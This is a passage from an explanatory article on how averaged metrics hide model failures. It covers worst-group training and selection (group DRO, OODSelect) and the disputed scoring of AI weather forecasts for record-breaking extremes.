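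The correction makes real failures harder to detect. If recall is 80% overall and 60% in one group, an analyst testing only that group needs about 36 events in it for an 80% chance of finding the difference. Testing all 89 groups raises the number of events needed in that group to about 80. Most combined groups have far fewer. *meval* lets users exclude groups below a minimum size, which avoids unreliable results but leaves the smallest groups unchecked.

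The choice of metric can also create gaps between groups when the model works equally well for all of them. In a test on skin lesions with *meval*, groups differed significantly in accuracy but not in AUROC, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some groups. F1, like AUPRC, depends on prevalence.

The usual measure of calibration error depends on the size of the group. Analysts sort patients into bins by predicted risk and average the absolute difference between the predicted and observed rates in each bin. Because the differences are absolute, chance errors don't cancel out. If every patient has a true and predicted risk of 20%, bins of ten patients will show an average error of about ten percentage points, and bins of 1,000 an error of about one. A small group will therefore look worse calibrated than a large one even when the model's probabilities are exactly right for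 both. *meval* includes a version of the measure that corrects for most of this bias.

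## Choosing a model by its average accuracy

When a validation set records which group each case belongs to, developers can use the groups to choose between models as well as to test them. If they choose by average accuracy, they may pick a model that fails in a small group even though another candidate does well in every group. They can instead choose by worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy in the group where it does worst.

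### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this choice. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. A model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background.

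| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that classified each bird by its background alone would be right for 4,555 of these 4,795 images, or 95%, but wrong for every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

Sagawa and colleagues first trained a standard image network in the ordinary way, by minimising the average loss over all training images. The loss measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer. The network's average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of the average, so failures on them barely lower it.

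The result was worse on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. It looks for the model that minimises

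max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

The average loss on any mix of the groups can't exceed the loss on the worst group. A model with a low worst-group loss will therefore do well even if the mix changes.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats four steps:

1. It draws a training image from one of the groups, each with equal probability.
2. It computes the model's loss on that image.
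3. It multiplies the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. It adjusts the model to reduce the loss on that image, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

For example, suppose four groups start with weights of 25%, η is 0.1, and the loss is 2 in one group and 0.1 in the others. After ten draws from each group, the first group's weight rises to 69%. As the model's loss on that group falls, the other groups regain influence.

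A simpler method gives each group a fixed weight, with larger weights for smaller groups. It works less well when some small groups are easy and some large ones are hard. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with fixed weights, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with group DRO.

With the usual training settings, group DRO did little good. A large network can fit every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the algorithm has almost nothing left to reduce. The network fails on new waterbirds on land because it has memorised the 56 examples without learning what they have in common. On CelebA, group DRO had exactly the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training. (The paper's text reports no improvement on any dataset, but its own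 results for Waterbirds show a rise from 60.0% to 76.9%.)

The remedy was much stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues added a penalty proportional to the sum of the model's squared parameters, and on Waterbirds they made it 10,000 times as strong as usual. The network could then no longer fit every training image, and the two methods differed in which images it got wrong. Accuracy on the worst group's training images fell to 35.7% under ordinary training, compared with 97.5% under group DRO. Stopping training after one pass through the data had a similar effect.

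Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and testing, 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group compared with 1.0 for the largest. Another version of the method therefore adds C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. This term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

| Training method | Penalty | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
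|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Usual | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary | Strong | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO | Usual | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | Strong | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, adjusted for group size | Strong | 93.7% | 90.5% | 93.4% | 87.8% |

### Why the validation set is part of the remedy

In this table, group DRO with the usual penalty has the highest average accuracy on Waterbirds, and ordinary training with a strong penalty has the highest on CelebA. The last row has the highest worst-group accuracy on both datasets. On CelebA, choosing by worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy lowers the average by 2.4 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 50 points. These are test scores, but validation scores would probably lead to similar choices. A method designed to protect small groups can therefore fail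 if developers tune it by average accuracy.

Choosing by worst-group accuracy requires group labels in the validation set and enough cases in each group. To get enough cases, Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each type of bird on land and half on water in their validation set. With the training set's mix, only about 14 of the 1,199 validation images would have shown waterbirds on land, and a single image would have changed that group's accuracy by seven points. They warn that tuning would be noisier in a typical application, where developers can't create extra cases for the rare groups.

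In *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues examined what developers can do without group labels. They trained over 10,000 models, using 20 methods and 12 datasets. On six of the datasets, they compared rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how much worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with an oracle that stopped at the best point for the worst group.

| Stop when this is highest on the validation set | Average loss, six datasets | CelebA | CheXpert X-rays |
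|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 points | 18.6 | 30.9 |
| Overall AUROC | 8.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Worst-class accuracy requires only the outcome labels, which every validation set has. In a yes-or-no task, it is the lower of recall and specificity. It probably works well because the worst group is often part of the rarer class, as blond men are part of the class of blond people. But it can miss a failure in a small part of a class, such as collapsed lungs without chest drains.

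One method in the study, which retrains the network's last layer on the validation set, reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.0% on Waterbirds without group labels, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training. The validation set's makers arranged its backgrounds to be unrelated to bird type, so their knowledge of the groups probably helped the method.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) studied a harder problem, in which the new data come from a source absent from both the training and validation sets. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image collections, each drawn from several sources, such as different wildlife cameras. They compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for new sources, including a version of group DRO, and tried three ways of choosing the settings. The first pools validation images from all the training sources. The second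 leaves out each training source in turn and scores the model on it. The third, an oracle, uses validation images from the new source.

Under all three ways of choosing settings, no special method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. This choice could matter far more than the method. Colored MNIST is an artificial set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label to a different degree in each source. On this set, a special method called invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% when tuned on pooled validation images and 70.2% when tuned with the oracle. Ordinary training scored 52.0% and 58.5%. A researcher who used the oracle only for the new method would therefore report an advantage of 18 points. The advantage is 12 points if both use the oracle, and there is none if both use the pooled images.

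Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, because every way of choosing them depends on an assumption about how new data will resemble old data. The choice of selection method usually mattered less on natural images. For ordinary training, choosing settings by leaving out whole sources gave an average accuracy 3.2 points lower than choosing them on pooled data, and the coloured digits accounted for 2.5 of those points.

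### Accuracy on the line

Ordinary training may have held up so well because models that do better on familiar data usually do better on new data too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern across more than 3,000 models. Researchers had already seen it when they built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Miller's team also found it in other kinds of new data, including satellite images from later years and photographs from new wildlife cameras.

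The models lay close to a straight line when each one's accuracy on new data was plotted against its accuracy on familiar data. Both axes converted accuracy to the point below which a standard normal distribution has that share of its values, so 50% became 0, 84% became 1 and 97.7% became 2. The line's R² was 0.996 for the new ImageNet images and 0.984 for the satellite images. Changing a model's size or settings, or the amount of training data, moved the model along the line but rarely off it. Where this pattern holds, the model with the best average accuracy on familiar data is also a good choice for new data, even if every model loses accuracy there.

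Higher accuracy on familiar data does not always mean higher accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumours in tissue slides and found that those with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored between about 50% and 95% at a new one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the pattern, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on new data.

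### Subsets where better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the line is often a result of averaging over different kinds of new data. Their algorithm, OODSelect, searches the new data for a subset on which the pattern reverses. ("OOD" stands for "out-of-distribution", the usual term for data unlike the training data.)

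The researchers first train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out familiar cases. They then run every model on every new case and record whether it was right. Next, they fix a subset size and search for the subset of new cases that gives the lowest correlation, across models, between accuracy on the familiar data and accuracy on the subset. Because there are too many possible subsets to try them all, the algorithm gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty if they don't add up to the chosen size.

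In the largest example, 1,800 models learned from four public collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. The new data were 71,433 X-rays from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-CXR. The correlation was 0.86 on all of them and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, or 77%. (The paper's appendix gives −0.46 for a subset of this size, and −0.83 for one of 50,000.)

The ranking of models can reverse on such a large share of the data if the models differ much more on the rest. Suppose model A is right for 70% of the subset and 90% of the other images, while model B is right for 72% and 60%. Model A is worse on 77% of the images, but its overall accuracy is 74.6%, compared with 69.2% for model B. The correlation would be negative even if, as here, models with higher overall accuracy were only slightly worse on the subset, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy patients in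 the subset lose.

The table gives results from the appendix for five of the datasets. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models can't dominate it.

| New data | Cases | Correlation | Size of subset | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 50,000 | −0.83 | −0.87 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
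| Tumour slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Wildlife camera | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,000 | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The wildlife images come from a camera at a location absent from the training data. The selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the images left out were more like the training data, showing the animal centred and in daylight. In PACS, models were trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then tested on sketches. Only 6% of the sketches gave even a weak negative correlation.

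Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions don't change when they use rank correlations. This is true for the X-rays and the comments, but on the tumour slides and the sketches the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models may have produced the reversal there.

### Whether the subsets are real

A subset chosen for its results proves little if the same models are used to select and test it. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore divided their models at random, using 60% to select the subset, 20% to tune the search, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations. If the selected errors had been due to chance, the remaining models would not have repeated them. Similar networks might still share quirks, so the researchers also selected the subset with some network families and tested it with others. The X-ray correlation changed in strength but stayed negative.

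Random subsets of 50,000 X-rays had a correlation of 0.85, the same as the full set, so taking a smaller sample does not cause the reversal. Image difficulty may explain part of the reversal in small subsets, if the algorithm tends to select the hardest images, but it can't explain the −0.83 in the subset of 50,000. Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation near zero on the most frequently misclassified images, but in their appendix, the correlation for X-rays was −0.44 on the 7,500 hardest images and 0.80 on the 50,000 hardest.

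These controls do not rule out wrong labels. If an X-ray's label is wrong, a good model's prediction is more likely than a poor one's to differ from it, which the evaluation will count as an error. All good models would make such "errors", including those not used in the selection. The algorithm might therefore collect mislabelled images, or images labelled by different rules in Boston.

Models trained on general images and text, without specific training on the familiar X-rays, had a correlation of 0.94 on the selected X-rays. This counts against wrong labels as the cause of the reversal, because they should also have made the better models of this kind do worse. The evidence isn't conclusive, since these models may have seen the public datasets during training.

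It is also unclear which patients the X-ray subset represents. The label "pleural other", for conditions of the lining of the lungs, applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of all the new data. This small difference only weakly supports the claim, repeated by Jarvis (2026) in the MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions. Jarvis also quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The correlations support only the weaker claim that better models tended to do worse on those parts of the data. The 6% figure seems to come from the sketches, where the evidence is weakest.

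A hospital can't use OODSelect to screen a model before adopting it, because the algorithm needs hundreds of trained models and correct labels for the new patients' X-rays. If the hospital had those labels, it could compare its candidate models directly on the groups it cares about. The subsets OODSelect finds are more useful to researchers, who can test new methods on them without repeating the search.

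### The case against worst-group scores

The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, just as the highest score among many models tends to be too high. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in each of ten groups, and a test set has 50 cases from each. The lowest measured group accuracy will average about 83%. When a developer compares models by their worst-group accuracy, the differences may therefore be due to chance.

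*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how well four language models sort 253 answers that Japanese companies gave to investors into five classes, from strong refusal to strong commitment. In an extreme case of rarity, only two answers were strong refusals, so accuracy on that class could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, with a standard error of 35 points. Chang and colleagues left accuracy on each model's worst class out of their ranking because they had decided in advance to require at least 50 cases in the class that determines a score. Even that minimum is lenient, since an accuracy of 90% on 50 cases has a margin of error of about eight points.

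Raising accuracy on the worst group can also lower it on other groups. In the final comparison on Waterbirds, after a wider search over settings, ordinary training had an average accuracy of 97.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 63.7%, while group DRO had 93.5% and 91.4%. On 1,000 images with the same mix as the training set, group DRO would make 65 mistakes and ordinary training 30. About 12 of those images would show waterbirds on land, the smallest group. If this was also the worst group for ordinary training, group DRO would make at most one mistake on it instead of about four. Group DRO would then make about 12 extra mistakes in the other groups for each one it avoided in the smallest.

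This is a bad trade if all mistakes are equally harmful and the mix stays the same. If the four groups became equally common, the group DRO model would be right at least 91.4% of the time. The ordinarily trained model would be right at most 90.9% of the time, even if it made no mistakes outside its worst group. The choice depends on how likely the mix is to change and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

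A model with high worst-group accuracy can also raise many false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision in the class where precision was worst. One likely reason is that finding more members of a rare class usually requires flagging more cases. Yang and colleagues consider the lower precision alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis, and recommend reporting other metrics as well.

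Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the groups are defined. A group's accuracy is an average of its parts' accuracies, weighted by their size, so splitting a group can lower the worst-group accuracy but never raise it. Worst-group scores from two studies therefore aren't directly comparable if the studies divide the same data into different numbers of groups.

The groups must also reflect the cue that misleads the model. When Yang and colleagues gave group DRO only the type of bird, without the background, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.1%, only four points better than ordinary training. But the groups don't have to be exact. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four attributes, such as glasses and smiling, that had little to do with the problem, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy in the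 worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method used gender and 37.8% for ordinary training. Lipstick worked as a substitute because it is closely related to gender in these photographs. Developers who don't suspect a misleading cue may not have recorded anything related to it.

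## AI weather models and record-breaking extremes

An average can also hide rare extreme values, such as the temperature on the hottest day in a town's history. In the past few years, AI weather models have matched or beaten the best physics-based forecasts on RMSE while using a fraction of the computing power. Researchers disagree about how well these models forecast record-breaking weather, largely because they score the forecasts differently.

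### Why minimising squared error flattens forecasts

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of today's weather and solves equations for how the atmosphere will move. An AI model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another. Developers trained many of these models to minimise squared error, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of possible outcomes.

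Suppose there is an 80% chance that tomorrow's wind will reach 10 metres per second and a 20% chance that a storm will bring 30. The mean is 14. Forecasting 14 whenever this situation arises gives an RMSE of 8, and forecasting 10 gives 8.9. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible future. If that future includes the storm 20% of the time, independently of whether one comes, the RMSE is 11.3. The forecast of 14 has the lowest RMSE, but it never predicts a storm, and the wind speed it predicts will not occur. The further ahead the forecast, the more the possible futures differ and the smoother their mean becomes.

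### Records that AI models underestimated

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the highest wind speed between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied most of the AI models' training data. Any value in 2020 that went beyond these extremes counted as a record.

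This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The heat records make up only about 0.09% of all cases that year, so errors on them barely affect the overall score, as with the storm day in the earlier RMSE example. An error of 5°C on every heat record would raise an RMSE of 1.00°C to about 1.01°C.

Across all cases, the AI models had a lower RMSE than HRES for wind at nearly all lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). All except Pangu-Weather also did better on temperature at most lead times. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had the lowest RMSE for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest at short lead times. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

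The AI models also forecast too few records. Their forecasts were usually too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold. These errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if each model had a soft limit near the most extreme value in its training data. HRES had a much smaller bias. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem extrapolating beyond the range of their training data.

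### Training without strong cyclones

A direct way to test extrapolation is to remove the strongest events from a model's training data, as Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that it doesn't appear in the historical record (*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*).

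Sun and colleagues trained several versions of an AI weather model called FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and another on the data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3, 4 or 5, the three strongest categories. For the remaining versions, they removed these cyclones only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They then tested each version on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

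All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so a standard average score would not have shown that some were trained without strong cyclones. But Sun and colleagues found that the model trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. The results were more promising when the training data included strong cyclones from a different region. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

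### The forecaster's dilemma

The RMSE on records is a seriously flawed test because it includes only cases where an extreme event happened. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. The manager asks whether the demand forecast was too low, but nobody asks this on ordinary days. Even a good forecast will look too low if people check it only after unusually high demand.

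To see why, suppose the outcome is the sum of the forecast and independent noise, both normally distributed around zero with the same variance. The forecast is as good as it can be. When it is 2, for example, the outcome averages 2. Now take only the cases where the outcome was 4. The forecast and the noise have the same distribution and add up to 4, so each averages 2. The ideal forecast therefore looks too low by 2 on average, and by 3 when the outcome is 6.

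This error grows in proportion to the outcome even though the forecast has no cap. Growing underprediction like that found by Zhang and colleagues is therefore not enough to show that a model can't extrapolate. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result that doesn't require normal distributions. For given information, raising the threshold for an extreme discards the mildest remaining outcomes, so the average of the rest can only rise or stay the same, while the forecast doesn't change.

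Scoring forecasts only on extreme events also rewards exaggeration. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes in which a third of the variance was predictable. They compared an ideal forecast, a forecast that was always zero, and an "extremist" forecast that always added 2.5 to the ideal one.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
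|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecast is by far the worst overall but the best on the extremes. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster judged only after disasters does best by always predicting one. Their example is the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. After a trial over the failure to warn the public, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in 2012, but they were cleared on appeal.

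The dilemma depends on how predictable the outcome is. In the simulations, when most of the variance was predictable, the ideal forecast scored best even on the extremes. Weather is most predictable a day or two ahead, so selection should distort the results least at short lead times. HRES had its largest advantage at those lead times, which makes selection a doubtful explanation for it.

The flattening of AI forecasts can't fully explain that advantage either. In the example above, a physics-based model could have the same information as the ideal forecast but produce one possible future at random. When the outcome is 4, its forecasts would also average 2, because its noise is unrelated to the noise in the outcome. If both variances are 1, its mean squared error on these cases is 5.5, compared with 4.5 for the ideal mean forecast. A single realistic run should therefore do worse than an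 ideal mean forecast even on the extremes. For HRES to do better, it must have predicted extremes too readily, had more information about them or benefited from the data used to judge it, or the AI forecasts must have been flatter than an ideal mean.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and warned against using the RMSE on records as the only criterion. They also compared HRES and GraphCast on only the cases where both had forecast a record, which avoids selecting by outcome, and HRES was still more accurate. HRES also had higher precision than the AI models at the same recall.

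### Scores that count false alarms

Three scores for extremes differ in how they treat false alarms. Let x be the forecast, y the outcome and t the threshold above which an outcome is extreme, such as the previous heat record.

The outcome-weighted squared error is the average of (x − y)², where x is the forecast and y is the outcome, over the cases in which y exceeded the threshold t. It is the square of the RMSE that Zhang and colleagues calculated on records. A forecaster minimises it by forecasting the mean of the outcomes above t, even on days when an extreme is very unlikely.

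The threshold-weighted squared error, which Robert Taggart proposed in 2022, includes every case but ignores differences below the threshold.

| Case | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Hit (forecast and outcome above t) | (x − y)² |
| Miss (only the outcome above t) | (y − t)² |
| False alarm (only the forecast above t) | (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) |
| Neither above t | 0 |

Suppose the record is 40°C. A forecast of 38°C on a day that reaches 42°C gets a penalty of 4 points, while a forecast of 42°C on a day that reaches 38°C gets 4 + 8 = 12. The penalty for the false alarm is three times as large, although both errors are 4°C. The formula is asymmetric so that forecasting the mean gives the best expected score, as it does with ordinary squared error. If the mean is below the record, all forecasts at or below the record have equally good expected scores. The score therefore rewards models that forecast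 the mean, as AI models trained on squared error do.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is for forecasts that give probabilities for the whole range of outcomes. Its threshold-weighted version is

∫ (P(z) − o(z))² dz, for z from t to infinity

where P(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will exceed z, and o(z) is 1 if it does and 0 if not. The ordinary CRPS uses the same integral over all values of z. Both are proper scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities.

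Suppose that tomorrow there is a 70% chance that the temperature will stay below the record of 40°C, a 20% chance of 41°C and a 10% chance of 42°C. A forecaster who states these probabilities will score 0.30 on average, where lower is better. Ruling out a record would average 0.40, and forecasting 42°C with certainty would average 1.60. If only record-breaking days counted, stating the true probabilities would average 0.77, and forecasting 42°C with certainty would do better, averaging 0.67.

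In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the ideal forecast has a threshold-weighted CRPS of 0.018, where lower is better. The extremist forecast scores much worse, at 0.575, but the forecast that ignores all current information scores 0.019, barely worse than the ideal one. In further simulations, tests based on weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the superior forecast than tests based on ordinary scores.

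### The same forecasts under different scores

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied all three kinds of score to the same forecasts. Zhang was also the lead author of the earlier study. The researchers compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, Aurora, on heat, cold and wind records over land in 2022. They used the versions of the AI models meant for daily use and judged all four models against the same data.

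None of the four models gives probabilities, so the researchers used a method from *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026). The method turns each forecast into probabilities based on what happened after similar forecasts from the same model, and requires that a higher forecast never imply lower temperatures. If 41°C often follows a forecast of 38°C, the method treats a 38°C forecast as a warning of 41°C. The resulting "potential" CRPS measures how much information a forecast contains and ignores errors that a statistical correction could remove.

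| Score | Which model did best |
|---|---|
| Outcome-weighted squared error | HRES in general, for all three kinds of record |
| Threshold-weighted squared error | Aurora in general, with HRES clearly worst at longer lead times |
| Potential threshold-weighted CRPS | HRES at short lead times, with Aurora or GraphCast often ahead later |

Biegert and colleagues explain the reversal by counting errors. They report rates, which the next table converts into errors per 100 records that occurred.

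| | Heat: missed | Heat: false alarms | Cold: missed | Cold: false alarms | Wind: missed | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47 | 99 | 49 | 43 | 62 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 30 | 70 | 18 | 91 | 19 |
| Aurora | 73 | 11 | 65 | 10 | 90 | 6 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 18 | 94 | 4 | 96 | 14 |

HRES missed the fewest records and raised the most false alarms. The outcome-weighted score does not count those false alarms, but they make up 65% to 86% of HRES's total penalty under the threshold-weighted squared error. Misses usually make up the largest part of the AI models' penalty under that measure.

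Neither squared error accounts for the relative harm of misses and false alarms. For every 100 heat records, HRES caught 26 more than Aurora and raised 88 more false alarms, or 3.3 for each extra record caught. For cold and wind records, it raised about two more false alarms for each extra record caught. A warning service that would accept four false alarms to avoid one miss should therefore prefer HRES's unadjusted forecasts to Aurora's. HRES also scores highest for all three kinds of record on Gilbert's ratio of verification, which comes from the dispute over Finley's tornado forecasts, though its lead for heat is small (0.27 against 0.24 for Aurora).

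The service could also adjust Aurora's forecasts, for instance by issuing a warning whenever they come within a degree of the record. Using forecasts for 2020, Biegert, Allen and colleagues split the threshold-weighted squared error into a part that reflects information and a part that reflects miscalibration. The models differed mainly in calibration. They had roughly similar amounts of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather had somewhat less. GraphCast had a better potential score than HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time.

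A potential score is optimistic because the method fits the correction to the same cases it then scores. When Biegert, Allen and colleagues fitted the correction on 2018 and 2019 and tested it on 2020, the ranking of HRES and Pangu-Weather was largely the same for moderate extremes. The gap between potential and actual scores generally widened as the threshold rose, so potential scores are least reliable for records.

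### Probabilistic AI models

Weather services usually run an ensemble of several dozen forecasts, rather than relying on a single one, to represent the range of possible outcomes. Newer AI models also produce ensembles, which allows a fairer comparison with physics-based ones. Two studies from October 2026 compared AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on records set in 2022.

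In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score (the mean squared error of the forecast probabilities, so lower is better) was 24% lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. Both also did better than the physics-based ensemble on the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) at every lead time from 12 hours to five days.

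Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 forecasts in the physics-based ensemble. The figure was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, the observed temperature was above every member of the physics-based ensemble, even in the forecast made 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave such temperatures a substantial probability.

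Much of this failure is easy to correct. Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical adjustment to the physics-based ensemble, fitting it separately for each location with forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The share of records above every ensemble member then fell to between 9% and 16%, as low as for the AI models. But the adjusted ensemble predicted too many records, and its Brier score was still worse than the AI models' scores.

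Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES, which is a single run, was above the ensemble's mean in more than 80% of record-breaking cases. They argue that its error on records is low because a single run doesn't shrink towards the mean. This is only part of the explanation, since a run drawn at random from the ensemble would be above the mean only about half the time, even in record-breaking cases. HRES must have been warmer than the ensemble in these cases for some other reason, such as its finer resolution or a closer match with the data used to judge it.

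Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on heat, cold and wind. They divided each new record's margin over the old one by the local year-to-year variation in monthly extremes. For forecasts two days ahead, the AI models had a better threshold-weighted CRPS than the physics-based ensemble.

| | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
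| Heat | 18% to 34% | 55% to 62% |
| Cold | 34% to 41% | 20% to 42% |
| Wind, three best models | 16% to 19% | still positive |
| Wind, GenCast-mini | −29% | −37% |

GenCast-mini is a small version of GenCast, so its poor results for wind may not apply to the full version. Among the other models, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast fell about 5% behind the physics-based ensemble ten days ahead, on winds two standard deviations beyond the record. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead of the ensemble on wind at every lead time and margin. All the advantages at the old record shrank with lead time, and for heat they were only 2% to 10% after ten days.

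The improvement for heat came largely from days without a record. In WeatherNext 2's forecasts two days ahead, about 99% of the gain at the old record came from putting less probability on records that didn't happen. When a record did fall, the model's threshold-weighted penalty was about the same as that of the physics-based ensemble, and its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but a city preparing for a heatwave might reasonably care more about the days when the record falls. For cold, by contrast, all four AI models had smaller penalties on the events that happened, at a threshold two standard deviations beyond the old record.

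Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that the physics-based ensemble predicted the most extreme heat records about eight times as often as they occurred. Wessel and colleagues had found that the same ensemble predicted records too rarely. Wessel's group looked at less extreme records on a finer grid, but also used different data for the actual temperatures.

### Which dataset counts as the truth

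Because no instrument measures the temperature in every cell of a global grid, researchers rely on reconstructions that combine observations with a physics-based model. ERA5, the usual training data for AI models, is made with one fixed version of the European Centre's model, at a resolution of about 31 kilometres. An alternative is the HRES analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which each HRES forecast starts. It uses more recent versions of the model, at a resolution of about 9 kilometres.

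ERA5 and the HRES analysis differ on which days broke records. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-breaking cases in ERA5 in 2022 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. This is partly because they took the previous records from ERA5 for both counts. If the HRES analysis is usually warmer than ERA5 on some mountain, it will show record heat there even in ordinary weather.

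In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues evaluated the AI models against ERA5, but evaluated HRES against its own analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, using the same dataset for every model. The table shows the RMSE of two-day forecasts for records in 2020, with one dataset used both to identify the records and to provide the true values.

| | Dataset | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
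|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
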